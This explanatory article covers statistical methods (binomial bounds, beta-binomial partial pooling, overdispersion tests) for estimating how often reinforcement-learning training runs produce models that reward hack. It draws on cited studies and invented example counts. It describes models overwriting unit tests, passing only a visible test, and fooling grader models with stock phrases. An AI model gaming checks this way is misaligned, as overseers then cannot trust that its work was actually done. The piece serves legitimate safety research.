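# Pooling rare exploit counts across small variants of a training recipe

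## What is being pooled, and why not simply add up the runs?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that an automatic check accepts. If the check has a gap, the model can learn to get the reward without doing the task. For example, it may overwrite the unit tests that should judge its code, or give a grading model a stock phrase that the grader wrongly accepts. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they call a particular way of doing it an exploit. Some exploits appear in almost every training run, while others appear in one run and not in the next, even though only the random seed has changed. For exploits that appear only in some runs, the useful quantity is the probability that a training run of this kind ends with a model that has learned the exploit.

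Estimating that probability takes repeated trainings, and few groups can afford many. But they often have results from similar trainings that used another learning rate, a larger model or last month's version of the environment. Pooling means using those results to help estimate the probability for the training of interest. The obvious method is to add up all the results, but whether that is defensible depends on exactly what is being added.

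### Recipes, variants and runs

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a training *recipe* by its initial model, curriculum (the prompts and their order) and hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. The description should also include the environment, since a change to the test harness can open or close the loophole being studied. The *target recipe* is the one whose exploit probability we want to know. A *variant* is a recipe that differs from the target in one or a few settings. A *run* is one complete training under a recipe with its own random seed, and it scores 1 if the exploit emerged and 0 if it did not. A variant's *exploit count* is the sum of its runs' scores.

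Changing the seed changes whatever the recipe leaves open, above all which attempts the model samples. Papers differ in what they count as a change of seed and what they count as a change of recipe. Deng and colleagues treat two random prompt orders as two recipes and run each of them several times. In Lyu, Zhao and Qin's *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the seed number also determines how often each exploit appears in a preparatory fine-tuning stage, so two of their seeds are, strictly, two recipes. Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee an exact repeat either. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of work on reward hacking, mentions residual randomness in the software libraries that can change a run even when the seed is fixed.

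Changing only the seed can change the results substantially. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of a simulated running robot with identical hyperparameters. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (t-test, p = 0.0016). The onset of reward hacking also varies between runs. Deng and colleagues recorded the step at which at least half of a run's attempts were hacks, and used five real runs of a recipe to forecast the median step for five others. The forecast missed by 23.5% on average.

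### Why the run is the unit

Each run contains many *rollouts*, which are the attempts that the model samples during training. Deng and colleagues logged more than 19.3 million rollouts in 325 runs, or roughly 59,000 per run. If rollouts were treated as the sample, ten runs without an exploit would provide about 590,000 clean trials, giving a 95% upper bound on the exploit rate of about 0.0005%.

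That figure would be useless for predicting the next run, because rollouts within a run are strongly correlated. They come from one evolving set of weights, and each update depends on the rollouts before it. Once the model earns reward with an exploit, the update makes that exploit more likely on the following prompts. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, where a language model graded answers to maths problems, the first exploit to take hold had appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before exploitation set in, and it then crowded out most of the others.

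Counting such observations as if they were independent is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates it with network simulations, where a million packets from one run are a million observations of a single experimental unit. The guide's safe default is to summarise each run by one number and analyse those numbers. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment, and warns that mistaking the unit inflates the sample size and the number of false positives. For a training recipe, that unit is the run, because a learning rate is assigned to the whole run rather than to individual rollouts within it.

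Reducing a run to 0 or 1 requires a rule for deciding whether the model learned the exploit. Lyu and colleagues tested the model every ten steps by collecting 200 answers to evaluation problems. They counted an exploit as learned if its share of those answers was at least five percentage points above the starting level at two consecutive tests. They computed confidence intervals by resampling whole runs.

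If the n runs of a recipe have independent seeds and each has the same probability θ of learning the exploit, the exploit count y follows the binomial distribution:

P(y) = C(n, y) · θ^y · (1 − θ)^(n − y)

Here C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose which y of the n runs are the exploiting ones. The distribution makes no assumption about what happens inside a run, but it does require that the runs share nothing beyond the recipe. That condition can fail without being noticed. The 33 runs that Lyu and colleagues started from models with planted exploits used only three starting checkpoints. This is harmless if the checkpoint counts as part of the recipe, since the estimate then applies to that checkpoint. To estimate the rate over fresh checkpoints as well, though, these runs carry much less information than 33 independent runs would, because all the runs from one checkpoint share whatever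 makes it more or less likely to lead to exploits.

### Which runs belong in the denominator

A real set of counts shows a second problem. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on short Python problems with a deliberate loophole. The prompt showed only one of the tests, and passing that test earned the reward, minus a small penalty for long code. Ten runs had no further penalty. In ten others, the reward also fell by ten times the score of a probe, a small classifier that checks the model's internal states for signs of dishonesty.

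At step 120 the researchers sorted the runs by their results on 60 evaluation problems. A run had *collapsed* if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems. It was *hacking* if its pass rate on the visible test exceeded its pass rate on all tests by more than 0.3. Every other run counted as alive and honest. Of the ten runs without the penalty, seven were hacking, two had collapsed and one was honest. Of the ten with it, two were hacking, one had collapsed and seven were honest.

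The individual results support counting runs rather than attempts. Each of the seven hacking runs without the penalty passed the visible test on 90% to 100% of the problems and the full set of tests on one problem in 60. The two collapsed runs passed nothing. The sixty attempts within a run almost all had the same result, so counting them separately would have added very little information about how the next seed will turn out.

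It is less obvious how to treat the collapsed runs, and dropping them changes the rate. They did not learn the exploit, but they did not learn anything else either. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* notes about its own short trainings that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

| Runs in the denominator | Hacking, no penalty | Hacking, penalty weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 7/10 = 70% | 2/10 = 20% |
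| Without runs below 5% visible passes | 7/8 = 87.5% | 2/9 = 22% |
| Without runs below 10% visible passes | 7/7 = 100% | 2/9 = 22% |

The last row is hypothetical, but a small change of threshold would produce it. The one "honest" run without the penalty passed the visible test on 8.3% of problems and passed all tests on none of them, so a cut-off of 10% would have classed it as collapsed. In the penalised group, one of the two hacking runs had a gap of 0.333, just above the limit, so a limit of 0.35 would have reduced the exploit count from two to one.

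Ten is the right denominator for the chance that launching this recipe once will produce an exploiting model, and eight is right for the chance that a training run that produces a working model produces an exploiting one. Choosing between them after seeing the counts is not defensible, since the same ten runs then support anything from 70% to 100%. Runs with missing records raise the same problem. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues launched 16 seeds with each of two penalties but had held-out evaluations for only 11 of each. They explain that they added the evaluation after launching the first seeds, and they compare cheating during training in the logged and unlogged runs to show that the missing runs were not selected by their results. That explanation makes 11 an acceptable denominator, which would otherwise be suspect.

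### Six variants with ten runs each

Suppose a laboratory wants to estimate the exploit probability of a target recipe A and has also trained five variants of it, ten runs each. It decided beforehand to count every run it launched, including any that collapsed. The counts in this example are invented.

| Variant | Difference from the target | Exploit count | Separate rate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
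|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none (target recipe) | 0 of 10 | 0% | 25.9% |
| B | lower learning rate | 0 of 10 | 0% | 25.9% |
| C | higher learning rate | 1 of 10 | 10% | 39.4% |
| D | larger model | 4 of 10 | 40% | 69.6% |
| E | earlier environment version | 0 of 10 | 0% | 25.9% |
| F | more rollouts per prompt | 1 of 10 | 10% | 39.4% |

The last two columns treat each variant entirely by itself, which is *no pooling*. For a count of zero the bound follows directly from the binomial formula. The chance of seeing no exploit in n runs is (1 − θ)^n, and the bound is the value of θ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

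θ_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 10 runs of the target recipe shows the exploit, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the exploit's rate is 25.9%. Ten clean runs are therefore compatible with an exploit that emerges in a quarter of runs. The point estimate of 0% is also a poor forecast.

More runs of A would answer the question, but they would take a lot of compute. A bound of 4.9% requires 60 clean runs, 50 more than the laboratory has. Deng and colleagues put the average for a run with a four-billion-parameter model at about 49 GPU-hours on A100 chips, so those 50 runs would take roughly 2,450 GPU-hours. A bound of 1% would require 299 clean runs, or about 14,700 GPU-hours, well above the roughly 9,000 used for the whole SimHack dataset.

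*Complete pooling* adds up the counts from the sixty existing runs, assuming that all six variants have the same exploit probability. If all sixty runs had been clean, the upper bound on that probability would have been 1 − 0.05^(1/60), again 4.9%, without any further training.

If the six rates differ, sixty clean runs still limit their average to 4.9%, because that result is less likely with unequal rates than with equal rates that have the same average. But they do not limit A's own rate to 4.9%. If the other five variants cannot learn the exploit, their fifty runs provide no information about A, the target recipe. A rate of 25.9% for A would then produce sixty clean runs with a probability of exactly 5%, the same as before.

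Complete pooling of the actual counts gives 6 exploiting runs out of 60, a rate of 10% for every variant, with an upper bound of 18.8%. The zero for A is consistent with this, since a recipe with a true rate of 10% produces ten clean runs about 35% of the time (0.9^10). But four of the six exploiting runs come from D, the larger model, and without D the pooled rate is 2 of 50, or 4%. The estimate for A therefore depends heavily on whether someone also trained a larger model, and 10% looks much too low for D.

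Published counts can look just as uneven. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation in 12 of 21 runs (57%) on hard problems that started from models with planted exploits. They used seven grading models, with three runs each. All three runs learned an exploit with each of two graders, only one did with a third, and none did with xVerify, which the planted phrases almost never fooled. The total is adequate for describing the experiment, which is how the researchers used it, but it would be a very poor forecast for a new run with xVerify.

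*Partial pooling* gives each variant its own rate but uses the counts from all variants to estimate it. A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, compares the three approaches by how they treat the variance of the true rates in the population the items come from. Complete pooling sets this variance to zero, no pooling sets it to infinity, and partial pooling estimates it from the data.

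The tutorial's main example is 18 baseball players with 45 turns at bat each, whose results for the rest of the season are also known. Roberto Clemente had hit in 40% of his first 45 turns and Max Alvis in 16%, while the average over all players was 27%. Over the rest of the season, Clemente hit in 35% of his turns and Alvis in 20%, so each man's later rate fell between his early rate and the average. Two players prove little, and Alvis had only 70 turns left, but this pattern is expected when part of an early difference is luck.

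For the six variants, partial pooling puts the estimate for A between 0% and 10% and the estimate for D between 10% and 40%. The exact estimates depend on how much the rates appear to vary, which the beta-binomial model converts into a number of borrowed runs. Partial pooling also assumes that the variants are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known before the counts came in suggested that one was more prone to the exploit than the rest. That assumption is already open to doubt for a variant that uses a larger model.

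## How does a beta-binomial model share information between variants?

A beta-binomial model treats the exploit probabilities of all variants as draws from one distribution and estimates that distribution from the counts. It moves each variant's estimate most of the way to the average if the probabilities appear close together, but keeps it near the variant's observed rate if they appear to differ widely. Medical researchers use the model to combine side-effect counts from many trials, and ecologists use it for data such as the number of eggs that hatch in each clutch.

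### From rates to counts

The first step gives each variant its own exploit probability θ, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to

θ^(α − 1) · (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

When α and β are both large, the density has a narrow peak. When α is below 1 and β is above 1, the density is highest at zero, so many variants have rates close to zero and a few have high rates. Nothing known about reinforcement learning implies that exploit probabilities follow a beta distribution. *Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate* (Young-Xu and Chan, 2008) justifies the choice by the distribution's flexibility and quotes a statistician who in 1948 called it "a convenient approximation".

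Two combinations of α and β are easier to interpret than the parameters themselves. The *family mean*, μ = α/(α + β), is the average exploit probability over the population of variants. The *prior weight*, M = α + β, measures how tightly the rates cluster around that average:

Var(θ) = μ(1 − μ) / (M + 1)

In the second step, the n runs of a variant with rate θ produce an exploit count y that follows the binomial distribution. Nobody observes θ, so the probability of a count is the binomial probability averaged over all the values that θ could have. This average is the beta-binomial distribution:

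P(y) = C(n, y) · B(α + y, β + n − y) / B(α, β)

B(α, β) is the area under the curve θ^(α − 1) · (1 − θ)^(β − 1) between 0 and 1. For a count of zero the formula reduces to a simple product:

P(0) = β/M · (β + 1)/(M + 1) · … · (β + n − 1)/(M + n − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next run is clean, given that all earlier runs of the variant were clean. The factors increase because each clean run makes it more likely that the variant has a low rate. With a family mean of 10% and M = 6.36, the values estimated below for the six variants, the first factor is 90% and the tenth is 95.9%. The chance of ten clean runs is then 52%, compared with 35% if every variant had a rate of exactly 10%. The chance of four or more exploiting runs out of ten is also higher, at 7.0% instead of 1.3%.

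The mean count is nμ, as it would be with one shared rate. The variance has two parts. Runs scatter around their own variant's rate, which contributes n·μ(1 − μ)·M/(M + 1) on average, and the rates scatter around the family mean, which contributes n²·Var(θ). With ρ = 1/(M + 1), the sum is the expression that Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya (2017) give in *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios*:

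Var(y) = n · μ(1 − μ) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The quantity ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the correlation between the scores of two runs of the same variant when the variant is picked at random. Once a variant's rate is fixed, its runs are independent. But as long as the rate is unknown, one exploiting run is a sign that the rate is high and that the next run may exploit too. If ρ = 0, all variants have the same rate and the variance is the ordinary binomial one. If ρ were 1, each variant would exploit either in every run or in none. (Young-Xu and Chan print the variance as n·μ(1 − μ)·ρ, which cannot be right, because it would be zero when all variants share one rate. The error does not affect their estimation formulas.)

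### The estimate for one variant

Suppose first that α and β are known. Bayes' theorem multiplies the beta density by the binomial probability of the observed count, and the product is another beta density, with α + y in place of α and β + n − y in place of β. This updated distribution is called the posterior. Its mean can be written as a weighted average:

(α + y) / (M + n) = [n / (M + n)] · (y / n) + [M / (M + n)] · μ

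The posterior mean is a weighted average of the variant's own rate, with weight n, and the family mean, with weight M. The family therefore has the same effect as M additional runs of this variant, of which α produced an exploiting model and β did not. The posterior mean is also the probability that the next run of the variant will produce an exploiting model.

Statisticians call such a number of borrowed observations an effective sample size. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) gives it as α + β for a beta distribution, which is M. The Stan tutorial uses M − 2, because it treats the uniform distribution (α = β = 1) as having no earlier observations. For rare exploits, that convention can produce a negative count. The α of 0.636 in the next calculation would mean −0.364 exploiting runs. In the formula for the posterior mean,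 the weight is M.

### Fitting the six variants

In practice α and β have to be estimated. The simplest way is the moment method, which chooses them so that the mean and variance of the model match those of the data. The six variants had counts of 0, 0, 1, 4, 0 and 1 in ten runs each. Their mean is 1, so μ = 10%. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 12, an average of 2.0 per variant, while a shared rate of 10% would give a variance of only 0.9. Setting 2.0 = 0.9 · (1 + 9ρ) gives

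ρ = 11/81 = 0.136, M = 1/ρ − 1 = 6.36, α = μM = 0.636

The same result follows from Young-Xu and Chan's formula for k variants with equal numbers of runs, in which S is the sum of the squared deviations of the separate rates from μ (here 0.12):

ρ = n·S / [k(n − 1) · μ(1 − μ)] − 1/(n − 1)

Each estimate is then 61% the variant's own rate and 39% the family mean.

| Variants | Exploit count | Separate rate | Partial pooling | 95% upper bound, separate | 95% upper bound, partial pooling |
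|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3.9% | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| C, F | 1 of 10 | 10% | 10.0% | 39.4% | 24.1% |
| D | 4 of 10 | 40% | 28.3% | 69.6% | 47.6% |

The estimate for the target recipe A rises from 0% to 3.9%, and D's falls from 40% to 28.3%. The estimates for C and F don't change, because their own rates equal the family mean. That mean, 6 in 60, is less certain than it would be if the runs were independent. The factor 1 + 9ρ is 2.22, so the 60 runs provide as much information about the mean as 27 independent runs would, and the mean's standard error is 5.8 percentage points instead of 3.9.

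These results depend on whether the formula divides by k or k − 1. Young-Xu and Chan also give a general version for unequal numbers of runs, which divides by k − 1 when the numbers are equal, to correct for having estimated μ from the same counts. Dividing by 5 instead of 6 gives ρ = 0.185 and M = 4.4, which lowers the estimate for A to 3.1% and raises the one for D to 30.8%. The running example keeps M = 6.36.

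When the variants have different numbers of runs, the moment method weights variant i by n_i / (1 + (n_i − 1)ρ). These weights depend on ρ, which is unknown, so the calculation starts with simple weights, estimates ρ, updates the weights and repeats until the values settle. If the estimate of ρ is negative because the counts vary less than chance alone would produce, the usual rule is to set it to zero, which pools the variants completely.

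The usual alternative is maximum likelihood, which finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. The joint probability of the counts is the product of the beta-binomial probabilities of all variants. For the six variants, this method gives M = 6.5 and a family mean of 9.98%, almost the same as the moment method. The estimate for A is again 3.9%.

### What plugging in the estimates leaves out

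Both methods produce a single pair of values for μ and M, and the table above uses them as if they were known. This approach is called empirical Bayes. A fully Bayesian analysis instead gives μ and M their own prior distributions and averages over the values that remain plausible given the data.

A small grid shows the difference. Suppose that the family mean could be 5%, 10% or 20% and that M could be 2, 6.36 or 20, with all nine combinations equally plausible beforehand. Multiplying the beta-binomial probabilities of the six counts gives each combination a new weight:

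| Family mean | M = 2 | M = 6.36 | M = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 12% | 10% |
| 10% | 13% | 23% | 17% |
| 20% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

Plugging in the estimates gives the central cell a weight of 100%, although its weight based on the data is 23%. Across the nine cells, the estimate for A ranges from 0.8% to 13.3%. Taking the weighted average gives 4.1%, close to the plug-in value, and raises the 95% upper bound from 13.4% to about 14.5%. A real analysis would use continuous priors, which include more extreme values than this grid.

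In the Stan tutorial's baseball example, the prior on the family mean is uniform and the prior density for M is proportional to M^(−2.5) above 1. Even with 18 players at 45 turns each, the 80% interval for M runs from about 25 to 211. The right weight for the family mean could therefore be anywhere from about half to nearly five times the weight of a player's own record. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026), which borrows from the control groups of earlier experiments, also notes that past data reveal α and β only to a certain degree.

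According to *A second-order efficient empirical Bayes confidence interval* (2014), an early interval by Cox left out the uncertainty from estimating the prior's parameters, and Morris published an interval in 1983 that included it. Ignatiadis and Kankanala (2026), in *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics*, cite a result that the coverage error of plug-in intervals, which leave out this uncertainty, may shrink only logarithmically with the number of groups when the shape of the prior must also be estimated. They also reanalysed estimates of economic mobility for US neighbourhoods. The plug-in and fully Bayesian estimates were similar, but the fully Bayesian analysis showed much more uncertainty about how the neighbourhoods ranked.

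A second shortcut is to treat A's own rate as exactly 3.9%. The chance of ten more clean runs would then be 0.961^10, or 67%. Averaging over the posterior for A gives 73%, because the posterior includes rates near zero, which make ten clean runs much more likely. In the baseball data, this second shortcut makes forecasts far too precise. It would have reduced the standard deviation of Roberto Clemente's predicted hits over the rest of the season from 21 to 8.9.

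Even with α and β known exactly, the pooled bound of 13.4% has a weaker guarantee than the separate bound of 25.9%. The separate bound fails at most 5% of the time whatever the recipe's true rate, whereas the pooled bound fails 5% of the time on average over variants drawn from the family. For a recipe with a true rate of 14%, the pooled bound fails whenever ten runs come out clean, which happens 22% of the time (0.86^10). The average is still 5% because the bound never fails for recipes with rates below 13.4%. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (2022) distinguishes between inference across groups and inference about a specific group, and recommends considering different methods for the second. A laboratory about to deploy one particular recipe needs the second kind of inference.

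### A ceiling on borrowed information

If the laboratory trained thousands of variants and therefore knew α and β exactly, it would know the distribution of rates in the family but still not where A lies in it. Before running A, it would know only that A's rate comes from this beta distribution, which has the weight of M runs. The other variants are therefore worth at most about 6.4 runs of the target recipe, however many the laboratory trains.

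The approach to this ceiling can be calculated. One of the definitions of effective sample size that Neuenschwander and colleagues review divides the average variance of a single observation by the variance of the prior. If M is known and the family mean comes from k other variants with n runs each, this gives

equivalent runs of the target = (1 − ρ) / [ρ + (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / (kn)]

The first term in the denominator is the spread of the rates, which no amount of data reduces. The second is the uncertainty about the family mean, which shrinks as more variants are added.

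| Other variants, ten runs each | Total runs | Equivalent runs of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 200 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 6.3 |
| no limit | no limit | 6.4 |

The laboratory's five existing variants provide three quarters of the possible benefit. The next 950 runs would add the equivalent of 1.5 runs of A. For a recipe that nobody has trained yet, even perfect knowledge of the family would leave a 95% upper bound of 33%, whereas ten clean runs of the recipe itself, without borrowing, give 25.9%.

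The equivalence applies to the weight in the average and is not exact for upper bounds. Ten clean runs plus 6.4 more would give a separate bound of 16.7%, while the pooled bound for A is 13.4%. The pooled bound is lower because the fitted beta distribution has α below 1, which puts many variants' rates very close to zero, and a variant with ten clean runs is likely to be one of them. This extra reduction therefore depends more on the beta assumption than on any runs.

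Clinical trials borrow information in the same way. Neuenschwander and colleagues describe an arthritis trial that assigned 24 patients to the drug and only six to placebo, because eight earlier trials had provided data on how patients respond to placebo. They stress that an earlier patient cannot count as much as a new one, because response rates differ between trials. If the rates were identical, ρ would be zero, M would be infinite and there would be no ceiling.

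### Forty-one treatment arms

Young-Xu and Chan apply the model to data from 41 treatment arms (groups of patients receiving the same treatment) in 37 studies of terbinafine, an antifungal drug. The data set is large enough to show how the model treats groups of unequal size. Across all arms, 111 of 3,002 patients stopped treatment because of side effects, and 16 arms had no such patients.

Adding up all the patients gives a rate of 3.70% with a standard error of 0.34 percentage points. The beta-binomial model, fitted by maximum likelihood, gives 3.44% with a standard error of 0.59, because it takes into account that the arms differ by more than chance. The estimates of α and β are 1.24 and 34.73, so M is about 36. Applying the posterior mean to individual arms gives the following:

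| Patients who stopped | Separate rate | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 0% | 2.6% |
| 0 of 186 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 30 | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| 5 of 50 | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| 10 of 83 | 12.0% | 9.4% |

Two arms with no events, one with 12 patients and the other with 186, get very different estimates. Twelve patients provide little information, so the smaller arm's estimate is close to the family mean. In the larger arm, the observed rate of zero gets five times the weight of the family mean, so the estimate is much closer to zero.

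An arm's size has less influence on the family mean. Under the moment method's weights, the arm of 186 patients counts 3.3 times as much as the arm of 12, although it is more than 15 times as large. Beyond a certain size, more patients from the same arm mostly make the estimate of that arm's own rate more precise and add little information about the others. For the same reason, the data from all 3,002 patients provide at most about as much information about a new arm's rate as 36 patients in that arm would. This figure is uncertain, since the standard error of β alone is 15.

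Relative to the family mean, rates vary only slightly less among the terbinafine arms than among the six training variants, although the arms look much more alike when judged by M (36 versus 6.4). The standard deviation of the rates is 0.87 times the family mean for terbinafine and 1.1 times for the variants. A given relative spread corresponds to a larger M when the mean is lower, so a laboratory cannot estimate M from a common exploit and use it unchanged for a rare one.

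### Beta rates or normal log odds

The main alternative to the beta distribution is a normal distribution on the log odds of the exploit, ln(θ/(1 − θ)). *Copas‐Heckman‐Type Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Rare‐Event Meta‐Analysis* calls this the one-sample binomial-normal model. Both models use a binomial distribution for the counts, so neither requires adjusting a count of zero. The Stan tutorial recommends the log-odds version when the analysis should include known differences between groups, such as learning rate, although Young-Xu and Chan point out that the beta-binomial model can include them too. The posterior in the log-odds version has no simple formula and must be computed numerically.

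In the tutorial's fits to the baseball data, partial pooling narrows the range of batting rates from 16–40% to 22–32% with beta rates and to 24–29% with normal log odds. A second Stan tutorial, which fits only the log-odds model with different software, reports medians from 25% to 28%. The two models also use different priors for the spread, so the distribution's shape alone does not explain why the log-odds model pulls the rates closer together.

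Each model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the results from the rest of the season, so values closer to zero are better. No pooling scored −97.2, complete pooling −74.7, beta rates −74.3 and normal log odds −71.6. In this test, pooling improved the predictions a great deal, and the choice of pooling method mattered much less.

The choice between a beta-binomial model and a model with normal log odds can matter more when groups differ widely. *A comparison of observation-level random effect and Beta-Binomial models for modelling overdispersion* (Harrison, 2015) simulated how many of an imaginary lizard's eggs hatch, depending on how much prey the lizard has eaten. The true effect of prey was a slope of 0.6 on the log-odds scale. When the hatching rates came from a very dispersed beta distribution (M = 0.5), a model with normal log odds estimated the slope at 2.2. When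 the data had normal log odds and the model was beta-binomial, the estimate was 0.30. Both models gave estimates close to 0.6 when they matched the distribution used to simulate the data.

Much of the gap between the simulated slope of 0.6 and the beta-binomial estimate of 0.30 arises because they measure different effects, although Harrison treats the 0.30 as an underestimate. The 0.6 is the effect on one lizard's log odds, while the beta-binomial slope describes how the average hatching rate changes. Averaging over lizards that differ as much as those in the simulation (a standard deviation of 3 in the log odds) roughly halves the slope. The same distinction applies to exploit rates. The centre of a log-odds model is the rate of the median variant, which can be far below the family mean. The beta distribution fitted to the six variants has a mean of 10% and a median of 6.1%.

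All of Harrison's combinations of data and model gave accurate estimates when there was little dispersion (M = 10). The six variants, with M = 6.4, are closer to that case than to M = 0.5. Harrison advises anyone who models log odds as normal to fit a beta-binomial model too and compare the results. Here, the beta distribution gives 3.9% for A, 10% for C and 28.3% for D. A normal distribution of log odds with the same mean and standard deviation of rates gives about 4.6%, 9% and 29%.

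The two models differ at rates too low to observe. The beta distribution puts 17% of variants below an exploit rate of 1% and 4% below 0.1%. The normal distribution of log odds puts 7% and 0.04% below those rates. Yet the two models predict almost the same proportion of variants with no exploits in ten runs, 52% and 50%, so counts like these cannot show which model is right about very rare exploits.

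## Can a handful of variants show how much their rates differ?

Six variants with ten runs each give only a rough idea of how much their exploit probabilities differ. Partial pooling needs this information to set the prior weight M, which determines how far the estimate for the target recipe A moves towards the family mean. The problem is worse when exploits are rare, because variants with no exploits provide very little information about these differences. The standard estimate then often treats all variants as having the same exploit probability.

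### Too few variants and too few exploits

Extra runs improve the estimate of each variant's rate, but estimating the spread of the rates well requires more variants. Suppose the laboratory trained its six variants so often that it knew all six rates exactly, and the log odds of the rates follow a normal distribution. It would still have only six numbers to estimate that distribution's standard deviation from, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate.

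Even 41 groups leave a lot of uncertainty about M. For the terbinafine data, the standard error that Young-Xu and Chan report gives a rough 95% interval of 19 to 234.

When an exploit is rare, almost all the evidence that variants' rates differ comes from variants in which it emerged more than once. The six exploiting runs in the running example form 15 pairs. If all variants had the same rate, both runs would come from the same variant in an average of 2.3 pairs. They do in six pairs, all from D, the larger model, so the estimate of ρ = 0.136 (M = 6.36) depends on that one variant.

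### What happens without the larger model

Suppose the laboratory had never trained D. The other five variants have counts of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the family mean is 2 in 50, or 4%. The squared deviations from the mean count of 0.4 add up to 1.2, an average of 0.24 per variant. A shared rate of 4% would give a variance of 0.384, which is more than the counts show. Setting 0.24 = 0.384 · (1 + 9ρ) gives

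ρ = (0.625 − 1)/9 = −0.04

Setting this negative estimate to zero makes M infinite and turns partial pooling into complete pooling. Every variant now has an estimated rate of 4%, with an upper bound of 12.1%.

The estimate for A rises only from 3.9% to 4.0%, so the switch is easy to miss. But the family mean now has a weight of 100% instead of 39%, and A's own ten runs count no more than any other variant's. The estimates for C and F fall from 10% to 4%.

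These counts are weak evidence that the five rates are equal. If the family mean is 4% and exactly two of the fifty runs exploit, those two runs come from different variants 82% of the time when the rates are equal and 46% of the time when ρ = 0.136. The observed counts therefore favour equal rates by less than two to one, yet the moment method treats the rates as exactly equal.

Estimates of ρ at or below zero are common even when the variants' rates differ. If the laboratory repeatedly drew six variants from a family with a mean exploit rate of 10% and M = 6.36, and trained each variant ten times, about 31% of the resulting tables would either have an estimate of ρ at or below zero or contain no exploits.

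Maximum likelihood has the same problem. Günhan, Röver and Friede (2018) used it in *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* to reanalyse 37,773 medical meta-analyses, two thirds of which combined five or fewer studies. In at least 37% of the fits, the estimated heterogeneity between treatment effects was exactly zero (the paper's text implies 37%, while a figure caption gives 63%). The effects are unlikely to have been identical in so many cases.

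### Sixty runs without an exploit

If none of the sixty runs shows the exploit, the moment formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. Maximum likelihood cannot estimate ρ either, because it sets the family mean to zero, which makes sixty clean runs certain whatever the value of ρ.

An upper bound on the family mean therefore requires an assumption about ρ. For each assumed value, the bound is the mean that gives a 5% chance that all six variants are clean. At that mean, each variant's beta-binomial chance of ten clean runs is 0.05^(1/6), or 60.7%.

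| ρ | M | Chance of sixty clean runs if the family mean is 5% | 95% upper bound on the family mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 8.1% | 5.9% |
| 0.136 | 6.36 | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| 0.30 | 2.33 | 26.8% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 73.5% | 39.3% |

In the last row, each variant exploits either always or never, so the sixty runs amount to six observations. Few people would expect that of a training recipe, but a ρ of 0.136 is realistic. Sixty clean runs cannot rule it out, because a mean of 4.9% with ρ = 0 and a mean of 7.7% with ρ = 0.136 both produce sixty clean runs 5% of the time.

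The 4.9% bound still holds for the average rate of these six variants, but they may happen to have lower rates than the family as a whole. A laboratory that wants to predict a seventh variant's rate therefore needs the bound on the family mean.

### One run per variant

Training each variant only once cannot show how much their exploit rates differ, however many variants a laboratory trains. In the variance of an exploit count, ρ appears only multiplied by n − 1, so it drops out when n is 1.

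Suppose 60 variants, run once each, produce six exploits. Every variant might have a rate of 10%, or six variants might always exploit and the other 54 never. Both explanations fit these data, but they predict very different results for a second run of each variant.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) states that with m trials per group, the counts depend on the distribution of rates θ only through its first m moments, the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^m. One run per variant therefore lets us estimate only the average of θ, which is the family mean. Estimating the spread also requires the average of θ², so it takes at least two runs per variant.

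In theory, two runs per variant are enough to estimate how much the variants' rates differ, but in practice they often aren't. With 30 variants, two runs each and a family mean of 10%, the chance that no variant exploits twice is 74% if ρ = 0 and 51% if ρ = 0.136, so this is the most likely result in both cases.

### Testing whether the rates differ

Statisticians call variation beyond what one shared rate would produce *overdispersion*. Young-Xu and Chan recommend testing for it with Tarone's Z, which compares the squared deviations of the counts with their expected size under a shared rate p:

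Z = (E − Σnᵢ) / √(2 Σnᵢ(nᵢ − 1)), where E = Σ(yᵢ − nᵢp)² / (p(1 − p))

With many groups and equal rates, Z follows a standard normal distribution, so values above about 1.64 are significant at the 5% level. For the six variants E is 12/0.09 = 133.3, so

Z = (133.3 − 60)/√1080 = 2.23

The one-sided p-value is 1.3%.

The normal approximation exaggerates this evidence. Across all possible arrangements of the six exploiting runs among the sixty, 3.7% are at least as uneven as the real table. This exact p-value is almost three times the one from the normal approximation.

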